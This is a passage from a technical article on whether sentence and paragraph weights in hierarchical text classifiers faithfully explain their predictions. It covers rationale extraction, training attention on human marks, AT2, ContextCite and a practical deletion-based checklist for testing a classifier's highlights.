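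A single sentence shouldn't be enough to answer a MultiRC question, so the classifier's good result needs explaining. Glockner and colleagues examined the selected sentences and found that the classifier mostly accepted an answer when its words also appeared in the sentence. The accuracy scores alone would not have revealed this shortcut. Ordinary BERT did very well on the questions that the single-sentence classifiers could answer and badly on the rest, which suggests that it relied on similar shortcuts.

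*Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that can select several passages. It uses the numbered facts of a case to predict which of 40 articles of the human rights convention the applicant says a state violated. BERT encodes each paragraph, and two Transformer layers mix information between paragraphs. A sigmoid then gives each paragraph a score. The network keeps the vectors of paragraphs scoring above 0.5, replaces the rest with zeros, and takes the maximum at each vector position to form the document vector.

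Without further constraints, the network could simply select everything. Chalkidis and colleagues tried four additions to the loss:

- Sparsity is |T − s|, where s is the share of paragraphs selected and T is the target, here 0.3.
- Continuity is the share of neighbouring pairs in which the network selects one paragraph but not the other. It favours unbroken passages.
- Comprehensiveness is max(L − L′ + h, 0), where L is the prediction loss from the selected paragraphs, L′ is the loss from the unselected ones, and h is a margin. The penalty applies unless the unselected paragraphs do worse by at least h.
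- Singularity makes a similar comparison with a random selection of paragraphs. It counts for less the more the two selections overlap.

They introduced singularity because a selection can predict better than the leftover paragraphs and still miss something important. If three paragraphs matter and the network selects two, the third alone will probably predict worse than those two, so the comprehensiveness term may be satisfied. Comparing the selection with many random alternatives during training makes the network more likely to find the third.

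Continuity didn't help, probably because each numbered fact makes sense on its own. The best version used sparsity and singularity. Its F1 was 72.8 with all the paragraphs, 70.5 with the selected ones and 55.9 with the unselected ones. So the selected 30% of paragraphs were nearly enough, but the rest still contained a lot of usable information.

Chalkidis and colleagues also compared the selections with the paragraphs a lawyer had marked in 50 cases. When the lawyer had marked k paragraphs, they measured what share of the network's top k the lawyer had also marked. The average was 53.6%, against 35.1% for random selection. A version trained on the paragraphs that judges had cited in their decisions reached 51.4%, so the singularity term worked at least as well as this rough form of supervision.

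The guarantee is weaker than in the single-sentence design because the Transformer layers mix the paragraphs before the network selects any. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that some information probably leaks through. To prevent this, a developer can pass only the selected text to a separate classifier with its own encoder, as *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* does.

Even then, nobody knows why the selector chose those passages. A selector might, for example, learn to associate Kharkiv with police violence. When the city's name appears, it selects the paragraph about a beating, and the second classifier predicts a complaint of inhuman treatment. That prediction depends only on the beating, as the highlight suggests, but the selector might have chosen a different passage without the city's name. The single-sentence design mostly avoids this problem because the same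 score determines both the selection and the label, but it still doesn't show which words in the sentence mattered.

### Training the weights on human marks

A network can also be trained to produce sensible highlights. Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, used documents in which people had marked the sentences that supported the label. Their network first learns to estimate the probabilities that a sentence is evidence for the positive label, for the negative label, or for neither. The larger of the first two probabilities becomes the sentence's weight, and the document vector is the weighted sum of the sentence vectors.

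Like independent sigmoids, these weights don't have to sum to one. Each also has its own training target, unlike the weights in a HAN.

The researchers compared this network with one that uses HAN-style sentence attention and one that adds up the sentence vectors. Four of the tasks were to classify articles of about 300 sentences by whether a clinical trial's methods put its results at risk of bias. The table gives the percentage of documents each network labelled correctly.

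| | No weights | HAN-style attention | Trained on human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of patients | 72.6 | 74.1 | 77.4 |
| Concealment of the assignment | 72.9 | 73.7 | 76.1 |
| Blinding of patients and staff | 74.2 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| Blinding of outcome assessors | 63.6 | 63.3 | 69.7 |
| Film reviews | 87.1 | 86.7 | 90.4 |

Having people mark sentences helped on every task, while unsupervised attention clearly helped on only one or two. In the clinical articles, people had marked less than one sentence per document on average, and it is hard for a network to find those sentences from document labels alone.

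A sentence's contribution depends on its value as well as its weight, so the sentences with the highest weights are not necessarily those that most influenced the classification, although Zhang and colleagues say they are "by construction". The document vector here is a plain sum, so dropping a sentence's vector lowers a class score by exactly that sentence's contribution. That contribution would be easy to compute, but the explanations rank sentences by weight alone.

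*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of making word attention resemble human marks. One penalises spread-out weights, one trains on marks generated by simple rules about nouns, verbs and adjectives, and one trains on human marks. All three improved agreement with people to some extent.

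The penalty on spread-out weights needed careful tuning. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, a strong penalty lowered the F-score from about 0.815 to 0.793 and, in one example, concentrated the weights on "with" and "rug". Training the softmax weights directly on human marks didn't work, so Nguyen and colleagues trained a sigmoid of the raw scores to match the marks, while the network still used the softmax weights for its predictions.

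They also found that, with every method, agreement with people was harder to get with three or five recurrent layers than with one. This suggests that mixing information between words makes plausible highlights harder to get, as well as faithful ones. Their experiments used short texts and word weights, so the size of the effect on sentence weights is unknown.

The study was about plausibility, as its title makes clear. Supervision can even make an unfaithful explanation more convincing. Suppose a HAN learns to put most of its weight on the scallops sentence because people marked it. If the sentence encoder has copied the mention of Phoenix into that sentence's vector, the network can still base its five-star prediction on Phoenix, and the display will look more convincing than before.

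Recent systems still pool passages by supervised scores. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (Li, Li and Wan, 2026) describes an entry in a contest to check scientific claims against the papers they cite. One component processes the claim with each of 20 or 30 paragraphs and learns from human annotations to give each paragraph an evidence score. A softmax turns the scores into weights for averaging the paragraph vectors, much as in a HAN.

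Li and colleagues then replaced the retrieved paragraphs with the ones people had marked as evidence, for every claim that had any. The F1 score for the labels rose only from 91.902 to 91.907. They conclude that the 20 retrieved paragraphs already gave the network enough context, which is plausible because nearly all the retrieved sets included at least one marked paragraph. For explanation, it would be more informative to remove the paragraphs with the highest evidence scores and count the labels that change.

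### Learning to predict deletions

Running 32 deletions for every document is expensive if there are millions of documents. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, do the deletions once, on a training set, and use them to learn how to read the attention weights. Their method, AT2, gives each attention head in a Transformer a coefficient:

score of sentence i = Σ_h θ_h × A_h(i)

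Here A_h(i) is the total attention that head h gives to the words of sentence i, and θ_h is the head's coefficient. Training sets the coefficients so that the scores predict how the output changes when random parts of the text are missing. A head whose attention is only weakly related to the output gets a coefficient near zero.

Training AT2 used 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new text takes less than half the time of one run. AT2 therefore takes less computation overall than doing 32 deletions for each text once there are more than about 2,000 texts to score. In tests on three language models, it performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many deletions for each text, even where averaged attention did badly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found that coefficients learned from general examples worked nearly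 as well as those learned from the task itself.

AT2 can't repair the sentence weights of an ordinary HAN, which has only one set of them. It would multiply every weight by the same coefficient, which leaves their ranking unchanged, or reverses it if the coefficient is negative. AT2 is better suited to hierarchical Transformers with many heads.

Mohapatra compared several of these methods on UltraBERT-JEV, the model that chooses among answer options. The comparison also includes an "evidence head", a small extra network that uses the model's internal vectors to predict which sentences people would mark as support for the chosen answer. It was trained on evidence labels from people and from a language model.

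The test used 889 items in which people had marked the evidence. Average precision is 1 if all the marked sentences rank above all the others. Agreement with deletions is the rank correlation between the changes a method predicts and the changes that occur when sentences are deleted.

| | Average precision | Top sentence is marked | Agreement with deletions | Milliseconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
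| Average attention | 0.25 | 14% | 0.09 | 69 |
| AT2 | 0.33 | 23% | 0.15 | 71 |
| ContextCite | 0.41 | 44% | 0.64 | 1,860 |
| Evidence head | 0.55 | 54% | not measured | 68 |
| Evidence head, differently trained encoder | 0.68 | 74% | not measured | 72 |

The first row uses averaged token attention from inside the encoder, not the pooling weights of a HAN, so its low scores don't show how a HAN's sentence weights would do on the same items.

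The evidence heads had an advantage because they were trained on the kind of marks used in the test, and most of the first head's lead came from two of the four datasets. On contracts, ContextCite beat it by 0.52 to 0.28. ContextCite also scored far higher on agreement with deletions, though it took about 27 times as long. AT2's good results on models that generate text didn't carry over to this encoder.

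Mohapatra trained the evidence heads with the encoder frozen and did not evaluate them as explanations of the decision. The model would choose the same answer without the evidence head.

### A control worth copying

*DocTrace* (Xiang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested the evidence cited by a system that answers questions about long documents with text, tables and charts. The system cites particular blocks of the document as it works towards an answer. Masking the cited evidence changed 82.8% of the originally correct answers, while masking uncited evidence changed 9.6%.

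The second number serves as the control, and the gap between the two is good evidence that the answers depended on the cited blocks.

The 82.8% figure isn't comparable with the 9% to 14% of labels that flipped when Serrano and Smith dropped a HAN's top sentence. Xiang and colleagues masked all the cited evidence rather than a single sentence. Many of their questions also have specific answers, such as a name or a number, which the system can't work out without the relevant block. They had also trained the system to reply that a question was unanswerable when the evidence was absent, while a star-rating classifier always has to choose a rating.

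### Checking the weights in your own classifier

The same kind of control works for sentence weights, and a developer can do the whole check in an afternoon if the classifier is small:

1. Collect a few hundred documents that the classifier didn't train on, including some that it gets wrong. Check the sentence splitting, so that the test doesn't end up deleting fragments such as "even."
2. Train a second copy of the classifier with equal sentence weights. If it is about as accurate, the learned weights probably explain little.
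3. In each document, delete the text of the sentence with the largest weight and rerun the entire network, including the encoders. Record whether the label flips and how far the probability of the original label falls.
4. Restore the sentence and do the same with several random sentences of similar length. The difference from step 3 shows how much the weights tell you.
5. Delete the top two or three sentences together, again with random controls, to catch redundant evidence. For long documents, fit a linear model to random deletions instead.
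6. Rank the sentences by weight times value, if the last layer is linear, and by the effect of deleting each one. If either ranking finds influential sentences much more reliably than the weights do, show users that one.
7. Ask people separately whether the highlighted sentences are good evidence, and don't use their answers to judge faithfulness.
8. Repeat the check after retraining, or when the classifier has to handle a new kind of document.

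Deleting each sentence in turn from 300 reviews of nine sentences each takes 2,700 runs. Mohapatra measured 29 milliseconds per decision for UltraBERT-JEV, and at that speed all the runs would take less than a minute and a half.
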